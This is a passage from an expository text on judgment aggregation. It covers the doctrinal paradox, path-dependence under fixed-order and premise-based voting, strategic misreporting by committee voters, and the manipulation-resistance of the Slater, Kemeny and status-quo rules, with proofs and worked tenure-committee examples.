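The original tenure ballots are 111, 100 and 010. The majority's answers are yes, yes and no, and the committee has to overturn one of them. It always overturns the one it reaches last. The outcome is 111 if tenure comes last, 100 if research does and 010 if teaching does, so each member's ballot is the outcome of some order.

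*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies this effect in detail. In its example, a government of three ministers must decide whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. All agree that the government can increase two kinds of spending without raising taxes, but not three, so 1110 is the only infeasible vector. The ministers hold 1100, 1010 and 0110, so the majority's answers are 1110.

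| Issue decided last | Education | Health care | Defence | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | no | yes | yes | no |
| Health care | yes | no | yes | no |
| Defence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Taxes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If taxes are decided last, the government raises them even though all three ministers oppose this. A fixed-order majority rule can override a unanimous vote only if some minimal infeasible combination has at least four answers. If the combination had only three, one would be the unanimous answer, and the majorities for the other two would share a voter. That voter would have given all three answers, but no voter can give an infeasible combination.

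Whoever chooses the order can therefore affect the outcome. A chair who wants more defence spending and knows the ministers' views can get it by putting any other issue last. Some order overturns the majority on an issue if and only if the majority's answer belongs to a minimal infeasible combination that consists entirely of majority answers. When it does, the chair can put the other issues in the combination first, and the majority answers on them will rule it out. Conversely, if earlier decisions rule out the majority's answer, they ultimately rest on majority answers that conflict with it. When the issue-wise majority is feasible, the order makes no difference.

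The order in which issues are considered can also affect an individual's conclusion, but only if their own opinions conflict. List imagines someone inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, that compulsory national service is unjustifiable if they should be, that such service reduces youth crime, and that it is justifiable if it does. This person will oppose national service if they start with freedom and support it if they start with crime. In a group, the order can affect the conclusion even when every member is consistent.

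List proves that when an agenda includes two propositions and their conjunction, no anonymous method that treats every proposition the same way, whether majority voting or another, can always give a complete outcome that doesn't depend on the order in which the propositions are decided.

Voters can exploit the order as well. Suppose the government decides on taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order. If everyone is honest, it has already approved two spending increases when it reaches defence, and it must reject the third. If Minister 3, who holds 0110, votes against health care, the government can approve defence instead, and the outcome changes from 1100 to 1010. She benefits from the lie if she cares more about defence than health care, but not if she cares more about health care or only counts how many issues match her view.

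List also states, as a theorem, that a voter with closeness-respecting preferences has no incentive to lie at a profile where every order gives the same outcome. This needs a further assumption, because a lie can make the outcome depend on the order. Suppose a new minister 3 wants more spending on education and defence, no more on health care, and higher taxes. The ballots are now 1100, 1010 and 1011. The majority judgment, 1010, is feasible, so it is the outcome in every order. These ballots are even aligned from left to right in List's sense, with minister 2 in the middle. But if the new minister reports 1111, health care gains a majority, the majority's answers become 1110, and the government must raise taxes if it decides them last. She then gets her way on taxes but no longer on health care. List's conclusion holds if the outcome after the lie is also the same in every order, because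 the rule then returns the issue-wise majority both times.

Whether the order's influence is objectionable depends on the reason for the order. List mentions courts that must respect precedent, and governments that would lose credibility or money by reversing earlier commitments. The order may also reflect a view about which questions are more fundamental. Its influence is hardest to defend when no issue has priority over the others, as in a ranking. With the ballots of Condorcet's paradox, the result is $abc$, $bca$ or $cab$ depending on which comparison comes last, and nothing about the alternatives gives a reason to put one comparison last rather than another.

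### Deciding the premises first

Among majority rules that decide issues in a fixed order, premise-based voting arguably has the most natural order, because it settles the reasons before the decision that depends on them. Slavkovik points out that it requires an agenda that divides into premises and conclusions, which not every agenda does.

No member can bring the decision on a premise into line with her own judgment by lying, but members 2 and 3 can each block tenure by denying a premise they believe. If member 2, who holds 100, denies that the lecturer is a good teacher, only member 1 affirms that premise, and the outcome changes from 111 to 010.

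The lie makes the group's judgment on teaching differ from hers and gains her nothing on research, so it would not tempt a reason-oriented voter. But it would tempt voters whom Dietrich and List call *outcome-oriented*, who care only about whether the group's conclusion matches their own. Premise-based voting is therefore not strategy-proof for outcome-oriented voters.

Deciding the conclusion first reverses which members have a reason to lie. The committee votes on tenure, then teaching, then research, with earlier answers constraining later ones. Unlike ordinary conclusion-based voting, this procedure gives a complete judgment. Outcome-oriented members have no reason to lie, because lying can't get them the tenure decision they want.

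Reason-oriented members might have an incentive to misreport. On the original ballots the outcome is 100, since the majorities against tenure and for teaching together rule out a yes on research. Member 3, who holds 010, disagrees with the group on both premises. If she reports 111, tenure passes two to one, and the committee must find the lecturer good at both. She gets the finding she wants on research, but the committee also grants tenure to someone she thinks doesn't deserve it. Only a member with no interest in the decision would do this, so the example is less worrying in a tenure committee than in a court whose findings will bind later cases.

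A designer who knows which issues the members care about can thus put those issues first. Dietrich and List suggest that reason-orientation makes sense when the premises have consequences of their own, such as setting precedents. Many advocates of deliberative democracy, who think groups should decide by publicly discussing reasons, expect members who deliberate together to be reason-oriented. Economists more often assume that people care about outcomes. Dietrich and List regard what members care about as an empirical question.

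### Why the two procedures can reach the same decision

Dietrich and List prove that premise-based and conclusion-based voting lead to the same conclusion when the members are outcome-oriented and vote as strategically as they can.

A ballot is *weakly dominant* for a voter if no other ballot would give her a better result, whatever the others submit. Under premise-based voting, 000 is weakly dominant for outcome-oriented members who oppose tenure and 111 for those who favour it, because an extra no on a premise can never help tenure pass. If everyone submits these ballots, each premise gets as many yes votes as there are members who favour tenure, so the outcome matches the majority view on tenure.

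Under conclusion-based voting, the same members can vote honestly and the decision is the same. The theorem covers any number of premises, and also agendas where one true premise is enough for the conclusion, though there the members who favour the conclusion are the ones who lie. Suppose the university renews the contract of anyone who is good at teaching or research. One member thinks the lecturer is good only at teaching, another only at research, and the third at neither. Neither premise has a majority, so premise-based voting refuses renewal. Either of the two members who favour renewal can secure it by voting yes on both premises.

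If members may also reject the university's tenure rule, supporters of tenure may have to lie too, because premise-based voting, as Dietrich and List define it, always applies the rule, whatever members think of it. A member who believes good teaching alone is enough for tenure but thinks the lecturer is a poor researcher must vote yes on research to get the result she wants.

Outcome-oriented members whose true judgments match the original ballots submit 111, 000 and 000 under premise-based voting. The committee then records that the lecturer is bad at both teaching and research, although two of its three members believe the opposite about each. Conclusion-based voting reaches the same decision without recording either finding.

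This undermines the case for premise-based voting in groups of outcome-oriented members. The group no longer decides on reasons it endorses, and it is no longer more likely to reach the correct conclusion, since its conclusions are now the same as under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List present the result as a challenge to deliberative democrats who favour premise-based voting and assume that honest voting is easy to achieve.

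Lying about the premises can change the committee's decision only to the one a majority wants. If a majority favours tenure, its members vote yes on both premises, and no one else can block the decision. Lies by opponents matter only when most members oppose tenure but honest votes on the premises would have granted it. Whether these lies corrupt the procedure or correct it depends on which decision the committee should have reached.

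Two insincere voters can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose that of nine members, three hold 111, three hold 100 and three hold 010, so each premise has six votes and tenure passes. If two of the members who hold 100 vote no on teaching, it drops to four votes and tenure fails. If instead one member who holds 100 and one who holds 010 both switch to 000, each premise still passes with five votes. Opponents therefore succeed more easily if they concentrate on one premise.

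The equivalence also depends on members not caring about the premises at all. Suppose members 2 and 3 of the original committee care most about refusing tenure but would also like the findings to match their views.

| | Member 3 votes 010 honestly | Member 3 votes 000 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 2 votes 100 honestly | 111 | 100 |
| Member 2 votes 000 | 010 | 000 |

If exactly one of the two members lies, the committee adopts the honest member's exact judgment. Each therefore wants the other to lie, but if neither does, the committee grants tenure, which both think is the worst result. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Voting 000 is no longer weakly dominant, because an honest vote is better when the other member lies. Tenure still fails if they coordinate, but if they can't talk to each other, both may vote honestly and the committee will grant tenure.

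Other members may find it harder to work out which lie would help them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that manipulating premise-based voting can be computationally hard when the conclusions are complicated formulas and voters want the outcome to match their own judgments on as many issues as possible. But an outcome-oriented opponent of tenure only has to vote no on everything.

### Evidence on what people want

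Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), asked 1,092 people how a committee of seven administrators should vote on moving an employee to a position that required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators judged the employee young and four judged the employee trilingual, but only two judged the employee to be both. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they preferred a vote on the two criteria or a single vote on the whole profile.

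Bonnefon made the position much coveted in some versions of the story and unwanted in others. The second criterion also varied. It was either being trilingual or having strong experience managing a team, which is harder to combine with youth.

| | Criteria easy to combine | Criteria hard to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Position nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

The table gives the share of participants who strictly preferred voting on the criteria. That procedure moves the employee to the position, and more people supported it when the move was a reward than when it was a punishment. So people judge procedures partly by their results, as outcome-oriented voters would. But the effect was small, explaining about 1.5% of the variation in preferences. The perceived simplicity of each procedure explained about 16%, and most participants found the single vote simpler.

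Participants in this study chose a procedure for other people and had nothing at stake. The experiment shows that outcomes influence which rules people choose, but it doesn't measure how people vote under those rules. Someone who prefers the lenient procedure in a story may still vote honestly on a real committee, and someone who thinks groups should decide on reasons may still falsely deny a premise to stop an appointment.

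Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied laboratory elections under the Borda rule, not votes on connected issues. Surprisingly few participants manipulated, even when they knew that they had better information than the other voters about each other's preferences. The rate of manipulation rose significantly when they also learned how the others had voted.

It would be risky to infer from the Borda elections that premise-based voting is safe in practice. Under the Borda rule, the best lie generally depends on the other ballots, which may explain why voters lie more when they can see them. Under premise-based voting, an opponent of tenure who cares only about the outcome doesn't need to see the other ballots, since voting no on both premises never hurts her. If the participants were honest because they lacked information, premise-based voting would offer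 less protection than the Borda elections suggest, but if they were honest because they dislike lying, the protection would carry over. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving committee members a stake in the conclusion, hiding the other ballots, and counting how many deny a premise they believe.

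## Rules that replace an inconsistent majority with the nearest consistent judgment

A fixed-order rule always overturns the majority on whichever issue the group reaches last, even if another change would depart less from the majority view. The group can instead vote on every issue first, then change as little of the result as consistency requires.

### Vote, then correct

The group first applies an independent and monotone method $g$, such as majority voting, to each issue, ignoring the connections between the issues. If the resulting *provisional judgment* is feasible, it stands. If not, the group replaces it with the nearest feasible judgment, measured by a weighted Hamming distance in which every issue has a positive weight. If several feasible judgments are equally near, the group takes the one that comes first in an order fixed in advance.

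With majority voting and equal weights, this is the *Slater rule*, which Patrick Slater proposed for rankings in 1961. With an even number of voters, the rule also needs a fixed answer for each tied issue. The rule is anonymous because majority voting is anonymous and the correction uses only the majority's answers.

Dokow and Falik give the general construction. Any rule that keeps the provisional judgment when it is feasible retains much of the protection of $g$, which passes the strictest test. Partial manipulation, in which a voter gains at least one issue by lying, is possible only if her honest or false ballot leads to an infeasible provisional judgment, which the rule must correct.

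On the tenure agenda, the only infeasible result of a majority vote is 110. It differs from 111, 100 and 010 by one answer each, so the Slater rule has to break a three-way tie whenever it occurs. If the tie-breaking order puts 111 first, the rule is identical to premise-based voting. Unequal weights remove the tie, because the committee overturns the answer with the smallest weight.

Weights can also reproduce the rules of the previous section. If the issues have weights proportional to 8, 4, 2 and 1, keeping the majority's answer on one issue counts for more than keeping it on all later ones. The nearest feasible judgment is then the one a fixed-order majority rule reaches by taking the issues in turn. If $g$ copies the answer of each issue's owner instead of taking a majority, the same weights give a partition rule.

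Equal weights make the result depend on how the committee divides up its questions, so they are not neutral. If the committee adds an issue for the permanent office that comes automatically with tenure, the majority's answers on the original ballots become 1100. Granting tenure would overturn two of them, tenure and the office, while 1000 and 0100 each overturn only one. The committee can no longer grant tenure, although the added issue gives it nothing new to decide. Splitting the weight of tenure between the two linked issues restores the three-way tie.

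### Why a lie cannot gain without losing

These rules resist full manipulation on every agenda. The proof compares the honest and dishonest outcomes as candidates for correction.

Suppose voter $i$ has true judgment $x^i$. Let $p$ be the provisional judgment if she is honest and $q$ the one if she lies. Wherever $q$ agrees with her true judgment, $p$ does too, because $g$ is immune to partial manipulation.

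Let $z$ be the final outcome if she is honest and $w$ the outcome if she lies. Suppose the lie gains her a set of issues $G$ and loses her none, so $z$ and $w$ differ exactly on $G$, where $w$ gives her answers and $z$ gives the opposite ones. Write $\omega(S)$ for the total weight of a set of issues $S$. Let $G_p$ be the part of $G$ on which $p$ agrees with her, and $G_q$ the part on which $q$ does.

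At $p$ the rule chose $z$, so $z$ is at least as near to $p$ as $w$ is. Outside $G$ the two are equally good matches. Inside $G$, $z$ fails to match $p$ on $G_p$, and $w$ fails to match it on the rest. The weight of $G_p$ is therefore at most half that of $G$. At $q$ the rule chose $w$, so by the same reasoning the weight of $G_q$ is at least half. But $G_q$ is contained in $G_p$, which gives

$$\tfrac12\,\omega(G) \;\le\; \omega(G_q) \;\le\; \omega(G_p) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\omega(G).$$

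Every inequality must be an equality, so $z$ and $w$ are equally near to $p$ and equally near to $q$. Only the tie-breaking order can have decided between them, and it ranks the same one first both times. Hence $z = w$, so the lie did not change the outcome.

### Careless corrections

The last step of the proof requires that tie-breaking never favor $z$ over $w$ at one provisional judgment and $w$ over $z$ at another. Using a single order over all the feasible judgments ensures this, but a committee that breaks ties case by case may violate it.

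Suppose three voters must fill two posts from six candidates. Voter 1 wants candidates 1 and 2, voter 2 wants 2 and 3, and voter 3 wants 4 and 5. Only candidate 2 has a majority, so any pair that includes candidate 2 is a nearest feasible judgment. The committee customarily fills a single vacancy by seniority, which gives the other post to candidate 3. When both posts remain vacant, it takes the first two names on the list.

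If voter 1 votes for candidates 1 and 6 instead, every candidate has exactly one vote and nobody has a majority. All fifteen pairs are then equally near, so the committee appoints the first two names on the list, candidates 1 and 2, which is exactly voter 1's true judgment. Each custom is harmless alone, but the two customs rank the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3 in opposite orders.

The correction must also go to a *nearest* feasible judgment. Dokow and Falik warn that it isn't enough to choose a feasible *neighbour*, meaning a feasible judgment with no other feasible judgment between it and the provisional one, and a small example confirms this. Suppose tenure, an office and a pension always come together, so that only 000 and 111 are feasible. A committee of three requires one vote for tenure, two for the office and three for the pension. Two supporters produce 110, and one supporter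 produces 100.

Since 000 and 111 are the only feasible judgments, both are neighbours of the provisional judgments 110 and 100. A perverse rule could correct 110 to 000 and 100 to 111. Two supporters would then get 000, but they would get 111 if one of them voted no. Moving to the nearest feasible judgment corrects 110 to 111 and 100 to 000, which is ordinary majority voting.

Any fixed order favours some judgments over others. When a group ranks alternatives, this often means favouring some alternatives, which no choice of order can avoid. In Condorcet's paradox, for example, the ballots are $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. Renaming $a$ as $b$, $b$ as $c$ and $c$ as $a$ gives the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that treated all voters alike and all alternatives alike would therefore have to return a ranking that the renaming leaves unchanged, but the renaming changes every ranking.

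Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) show in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* that a rule that returns a single strict ranking can treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally if and only if every prime factor of the number of voters is larger than the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, this is possible for five or seven voters, but not for nine or any even number.

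### The Kemeny rule

The Slater rule does not account for how close each vote was, so overturning a five-to-four majority counts the same as overturning a unanimous one. The *Kemeny rule* chooses the feasible judgment with the smallest total distance to the voters' own judgments, again breaking ties by a fixed order. Dokow and Falik call it a social welfare maximiser, because it produces the greatest total welfare if each voter loses one unit of welfare for every issue on which the group disagrees with her.

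Following the majority on each issue minimises the total distance to the voters' judgments, so the Kemeny rule returns the issue-wise majority whenever it is feasible. When it is not, each overturned majority adds its margin to the total distance. The margin is the number of voters in the majority minus the number in the minority. The Kemeny rule therefore minimises the sum of the overturned margins, while the Slater rule minimises the number of overturned majorities.

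Consider two profiles for a tenure committee of nine, and let the Slater rule break ties in favour of 111.

| Ballots | Majority | Margins on teaching, research, tenure | Slater | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four 111, two 100, three 010 | 110 | 3, 5, 1 | 111 | 111 |
| two 111, three 100, four 010 | 110 | 1, 3, 5 | 111 | 010 |

In the second profile, seven of the nine members oppose tenure and only five think the lecturer is a good teacher, so the Kemeny rule overturns the narrow majority on teaching. The Slater rule gives the same result for both profiles because the majority's answers are the same in both, so it grants tenure with only two members in favor.

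The proof for the Slater rule doesn't carry over, since the cost of overturning an issue now changes with the ballots. Dokow and Falik use a different argument that doesn't need independence at all. Keep the notation $z$, $w$ and $G$, let $y$ be the false ballot, and let $S(\cdot)$ be the total distance from a judgment to the *other* voters' ballots. The rule chose $z$ when she was honest, so

$$S(z) + d_\omega(z, x^i) \;\le\; S(w) + d_\omega(w, x^i).$$

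Her true judgment is nearer to $w$ than to $z$ by exactly $\omega(G)$, so $S(w) - S(z) \ge \omega(G)$. The other voters must therefore favour $z$ by at least that much. When she submitted $y$, the rule chose $w$, which means that

$$S(w) - S(z) \;\le\; d_\omega(z, y) - d_\omega(w, y) \;\le\; \omega(G).$$

The last inequality holds because $z$ and $w$ differ only on $G$, so any ballot's distances to them differ by at most $\omega(G)$. Both comparisons must then be exact ties, and the fixed order breaks them the same way, so again $z = w$.

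The rule resists such lies because an honest ballot already pulls the group from $z$ towards $w$ as strongly as any ballot can. She therefore has nothing to gain by exaggerating. The argument uses only her own weights, so it still holds if voters have different weights. A committee could count the chair's ballot three times, or give a statistician's view of the research extra weight, without making full manipulation possible.

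How well the rule resists manipulation depends on the distance it uses. Suppose the distance between two judgments is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. The rule then selects the judgment that the largest number of voters submitted, so it is plurality, which is open to full manipulation. In the plurality example, the voter who believed $bca$ reported $cba$ and moved the group from $cab$ to $cba$. Her honest ballot was at distance 1 from both rankings, so it gave no support to $cba$ over $cab$. Under the Hamming distance it would have supported $cba$, because she agreed with $cba$ on more issues.

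### Profiles on which the two rules disagree

Dokow and Falik distinguish the rules using an agenda of six issues with only three feasible judgments, 110000, 001000 and 000111. These can represent policy packages containing two measures, one measure and three measures. Nine voters must choose one package.

| Judgment | Supporters | Distance from the majority's 000000 | Total distance to the ballots |
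|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 001000 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 000111 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

No measure has more than four votes, so the majority rejects them all. The Slater rule picks 001000, the package with the fewest supporters, because it overturns only one majority. The Kemeny rule picks 000111, which overturns three majorities of five to four. If one supporter of 000111 switches to 001000, each package has three supporters. The majority's answers are still 000000, but the Kemeny rule now picks 001000, whose total distance from the voters' judgments is 21, compared with 24 for 110000 and 27 for 000111. The Kemeny rule's choice therefore depends on more of the profile than the majority's answers.

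Equal weights penalise a package for containing many measures, so in the three-way split both rules select the smallest package only because of its size. If each package has a total weight of one, shared among its measures, the packages are all equally far apart. The Kemeny rule then selects the package with the most supporters, and the Slater rule always produces a three-way tie when no package has a majority.

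List's example of three ministers shows another difference between the Slater and Kemeny rules. The ministers hold the judgments 1100, 1010 and 0110 on education, health care, defence and taxes, and the only infeasible judgment is 1110, which is the majority judgment. Four feasible judgments are at distance one from 1110, so the Slater rule's choice among them depends on the tie-breaking order. One of the four is 1111, in which the government raises taxes against the wishes of all three ministers. The Kemeny rule does not raise taxes, because the total distance from 1111 to the ballots is 6, compared with 4 for each minister's own judgment.

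The Kemeny rule can overturn a unanimous vote, because several smaller majorities may together outweigh it. Suppose five voters each support a different package of two measures, with no measure in more than one package, and all five reject an eleventh measure. The only feasible judgments are to adopt one of the packages or the eleventh measure alone. Adopting a package overturns two majorities of four to one, whose margins add up to six votes. Adopting the eleventh measure overturns one unanimous vote, with a margin of five, so the rule adopts it.

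Rankings do not have this problem. Athanasoglou proved that if every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, so does the Kemeny rule. The same is true of the Slater rule. Suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, but the Slater ranking puts $b$ above $a$. Because every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, any alternative that loses to $b$ in a majority vote also loses to $a$, and any alternative that beats $a$ also beats $b$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ would therefore not increase the number of disagreements with the majority over other pairs, and it would remove the disagreement over $a$ and $b$, so the original ranking was not the nearest.

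### How often the majority needs correcting

Neither rule is independent on the tenure agenda, and the extent of the violation depends on how often the majority judgment is infeasible. Both rules return the majority judgment whenever it is feasible, so their distance from issue-wise majority, in Nehama's sense, equals the rate at which the majority judgment is infeasible.

Under impartial culture, the failure rate for the tenure committee rises from about 9% with three voters to nearly a quarter in very large groups. With an odd number of voters, the exact rate is the probability that both premises pass, which is one quarter, minus the probability that tenure passes as well:

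$$\Pr(\text{majority is } 110) = \tfrac14 - \Pr(\text{tenure has a majority}).$$

With three voters, a majority accepts both premises on 16 of the 64 profiles but votes for tenure on only 10, which leaves 6 that need correcting. These are the six ways of assigning the judgments 111, 100 and 010 to three people.

Three alternatives cause less trouble. With three voters, a cycle requires the ballots $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$ in some order, or the three opposite rankings. That makes 12 of the 216 profiles. In a very large group the rate tends to

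$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\tfrac13 \approx 8.8\%.$$

If the votes on the three comparisons were independent, the rate would be a quarter, the probability that three fair coins land the same way. But a voter who says yes to "$a$ over $b$" is less likely to say yes to "$b$ over $c$", so the three majorities are less likely to all go the same way.

These figures depend heavily on how voters are assumed to behave. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) mentions an analysis of the paradox in which every anonymous profile is equally likely. An anonymous profile records only how many voters submit each judgment, so this model makes lopsided groups much more common. The table gives the share of profiles that need correcting under both models.

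| Voters | Tenure, independent voters | Three alternatives, independent voters | Tenure, equally likely tallies | Three alternatives, equally likely tallies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Very many | 25% | 8.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Real groups may do far better or far worse. Suppose each member independently accepts each premise with probability 0.6, so that about 36% of members favour tenure. A large committee will then almost certainly accept both premises and reject tenure, which is inconsistent. At 0.75, about 56% favour tenure and the majority is almost always consistent. It is also almost always consistent at 0.4, because the majority rejects both premises. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that List gave conditions, for two or three premises, under which the probability of the paradox tends to one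 or to zero.

The failure rate can understate the opportunities for partial manipulation, because a voter may lie to cause an inconsistency. Suppose the Slater rule breaks ties in favour of 100, and the ballots are 111, 010 and 000. The majority is 010, which is feasible. If the third member reports 100 instead of 000, teaching and research each get two votes and tenure gets one. The majority is now 110, which the rule corrects to 100. She gets the answer she wants on research but loses the one she wants on teaching. If the rule put 111 first in the tie-breaking order, this lie would gain her nothing, and the only three-member profiles open to partial manipulation would be the six inconsistent ones.

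A low failure rate also doesn't show that the rules are safe against voters who want the outcome to match their own judgments on as many issues as possible. Both rules can be open to this kind of manipulation, called Hamming manipulation, when there are four or more alternatives.

### Three classes of rules for rankings

For rankings, immunity to full manipulation is the same as betweenness strategy-proofness. The Borda rule violates this condition. With three alternatives, it gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose voter 1 believes $abc$, the other two voters both submit $bac$, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier alternative. If voter 1 is honest, $b$ has five points, $a$ four and $c$ none, so the group adopts $bac$. If she reports $acb$ instead, $a$ and $b$ have four points each and $c$ has one, so the group adopts exactly the ranking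 she believes, $abc$.

She succeeded by ranking $b$ below $c$, which has nothing to do with how $a$ compares with $b$. Under majority voting on pairs, $b$ would still beat $a$ by two votes to one.

Bossert and Sprumont found three broad classes of rules that pass the test. One generalises the Kemeny rule. Athanasoglou explains that this class allows any positive weights on the pairs of alternatives, and different weights for different voters, as in the proof above. Lederer notes that the result for the Kemeny rule holds for any number of alternatives.

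Another class consists of *monotonic majority alterations*. These rules start from the majority's verdict on each pair of alternatives and, if these verdicts contain a cycle, alter them to produce a ranking. The alteration must satisfy a monotonicity condition as the majority's verdicts change. The class includes the Slater rule and rules that remove cycles step by step, following a fixed order over sets of pairs. The step-by-step rules resemble the fixed-order majority rules for general agendas.

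Under the remaining class, the *status-quo rules*, the group starts with a fixed ranking, the status quo, and reverses a pair only if every voter wants it reversed. Among the rankings it can reach this way, it chooses the one farthest from the status quo. The mathematicians Guilbaud and Rosenstiehl had proved that there is always exactly one such ranking.

These rules are immune to full manipulation. Suppose a voter's lie changed the outcome from $z$ to $w$, gaining her some pairs and losing none. Her true judgment can differ from $z$ only on pairs that she wanted reversed and the group left alone, so every pair she gained is a further departure from the status quo. She truly supports every reversal in $w$, and so does everyone else, since otherwise the rule could not have returned $w$. The group could therefore have adopted $w$ when she was honest, and it would have done so because $w$ is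 farther from the status quo than $z$.

The argument extends to any agenda if the group starts from a feasible default judgment and breaks ties in a fixed order. On the tenure agenda with default 000, the resulting rule is the unanimity rule.

The drawback is that the status quo can prevail over unanimous opposition. Let the status quo be $abc$ and the ballots $cab$ and $bca$. Both voters put $c$ above $a$, but this is the only pair that both want reversed, and reversing it alone would create a cycle, so the group keeps $abc$. The near-consistent default rule for three alternatives would reverse the pair and return the cycle. Athanasoglou extends an example of this kind to any number of alternatives. With six alternatives and five voters, the rule, unlike the Kemeny rule, can return a ranking that disagrees with each voter on 14 of the 15 pairs, even though the opposite ranking disagrees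 with each voter on only one.

Status-quo rules also have a defence unrelated to manipulation. Harless (2016), in *Solidarity in preference aggregation*, studied the condition that when one person's preferences change, everyone else should either all gain or all lose. A strong version is incompatible with efficiency, but a weaker version, combined with efficiency, leads to the status-quo rules. This makes some sense, because a voter who becomes more willing to depart from the status quo can only widen the set of changes that all can accept.

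Betweenness strategy-proofness is a weak test, but it excludes some unattractive rules that pass an even weaker one. Athanasoglou and colleagues define *minimal strategy-proofness*, which forbids only lies that get a voter her exact ranking when honesty would not. They give a rule that adopts voter 1's ranking if voters 1 and 2 agree and voter 3's ranking otherwise. No voter can get her exact ranking by lying, so the rule passes this test. But if the ballots are $abc$, $bac$ and $cba$, the honest outcome is $cba$, the reverse of voter 1's ranking. If she reports $bac$ instead, she agrees with voter 2 and the outcome becomes $bac$, which differs from her ranking on one pair instead of three.

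### Merging beliefs that leave some questions open

Computer scientists developed similar rules for combining databases or the beliefs of several agents. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, study operators that take a set of acceptable judgments from each agent, whereas judgment aggregation takes only one. A common operator measures the distance from a judgment to the nearest member of each agent's set, adds up these distances, and returns every judgment with the smallest total. If every agent accepts exactly one judgment, this is the Kemeny rule without tie-breaking.

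With larger sets, someone can benefit from lying. In one example, three friends planning a holiday decide whether to take a long one, whether to go to the seaside and whether to go to the mountains. Each plan is written as three digits in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. The operator returns 000, 001 and 110, each at a total distance of one from the friends' sets. The friends might then choose 110, a long holiday at the seaside only, which Marie does not want.

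If Marie conceals that she would accept 111, her distance from 110 rises from one to two, and the operator returns only 000 and 001, both of which she accepts. The proof for the Kemeny rule fails here because her honest report does not maximize her distance from 110. Although 111 was not going to win, accepting it puts her closer to 110. A voter who submits a single judgment cannot manipulate the result in this way.

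The friends could prevent this lie by using the distance that is 0 for an acceptable judgment and 1 for any other. The operator then returns the judgments that the most friends accept, which are again 000, 001 and 110, with two friends each. Marie can't reduce support for 110, which she never accepted, or increase support for 000 or 001, which she already accepts. The same distance turns the Kemeny rule into plurality when everyone submits a single judgment. It stops people from gaining by lying if they care only whether the result is acceptable, but not if they prefer results that agree with them on more issues.

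## When voters count the issues on which they get their way

The Slater and Kemeny rules prevent lies that win a voter some issues without losing her any. But many tempting lies win some issues and lose others. A voter who counts issues will give up one to win two, which is a Hamming manipulation. The near-dictatorial rule, under which a second voter decides one issue, prevents this on every agenda but gives no one else any influence. Whether a rule that treats all voters alike can prevent it depends on the agenda.

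### Two conditions for a successful lie

Dokow and Falik ask when such a lie can succeed against a rule that corrects an infeasible provisional judgment to the nearest feasible one. They assume that the voters and the rule weigh the issues in the same way. Let $v$ be the provisional judgment when voter $i$ is honest and $u$ the provisional judgment when she lies. They prove that a Hamming manipulation is possible only if

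- no feasible judgment lies between $v$ and $u$, which means in particular that $v$ and $u$ are both infeasible;
- $v$ and $u$ contain different sets of minimal infeasible combinations.

For the condition on feasible judgments in between, recall that the provisional method is immune to partial manipulation. Wherever $u$ agrees with the voter's true judgment $x^i$, so does $v$, and $v$ therefore lies on a shortest path from $x^i$ to $u$. Suppose some feasible $t$ lies between $v$ and $u$, so that it is on this path too. Write $h(v)$ and $h(u)$ for the final outcomes. Since $h(v)$ is at least as near to $v$ as $t$ is, and $h(u)$ at least as near to $u$,

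$$d(x^i, h(v)) \le d(x^i, v) + d(v, t) = d(x^i, t) = d(x^i, u) - d(t, u) \le d(x^i, h(u)).$$

The lie does not bring the outcome any closer.

For the condition on infeasible combinations, suppose that $v$ and $u$ contain the same ones. Making $v$ feasible requires reversing at least one answer in each combination. Conversely, if a set of reversals changes at least one answer in each combination and none of the reversals is superfluous, the result is feasible. The unreversed answers contain no infeasible combination, so some feasible judgment agrees with all of them. That judgment must make every reversal in the set, because none is superfluous, so it is the same as the result.

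The issues on which $v$ and $u$ differ belong to none of these combinations, so the same reversals repair $u$ at the same cost, and the rule makes the same repair to both. The two outcomes therefore differ only where $v$ and $u$ do. On those issues $v$ has the voter's true answers, so with $u$ she loses all of them and gains nothing.

This last argument requires the rule to break ties between equally small repairs in the same way at $v$ and at $u$. Dictionary order, which compares two judgments at the first issue on which they differ, ensures this, but an arbitrary fixed order does not. Suppose the tenure committee also votes on an unrelated fourth issue, and the ballots are 1111, 1000 and 0101. The majority is 1101, and the nearest consistent judgments are 1111, 1001 and 0101, which are tied. If the fixed order starts with 1111 and then 0100, the outcome is 1111, which differs from member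 3's judgment on two issues. If she changes her vote on the unrelated issue and reports 0100, the majority becomes 1100 and the tie is broken in favor of 0100, which differs from her judgment on only one issue.

### Agendas where the correction is safe

On the tenure agenda with the university's rule fixed, majority voting can produce only one infeasible result, 110. Manipulation requires two different infeasible results, so the corrected majority is immune to manipulation if the correction uses the members' own weights.

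If the committee weighs all issues equally and breaks ties in favour of 111, the rule is premise-based voting. Member 3 then still gains by reporting 000 if she cares more about tenure than about research, so the proviso matters.

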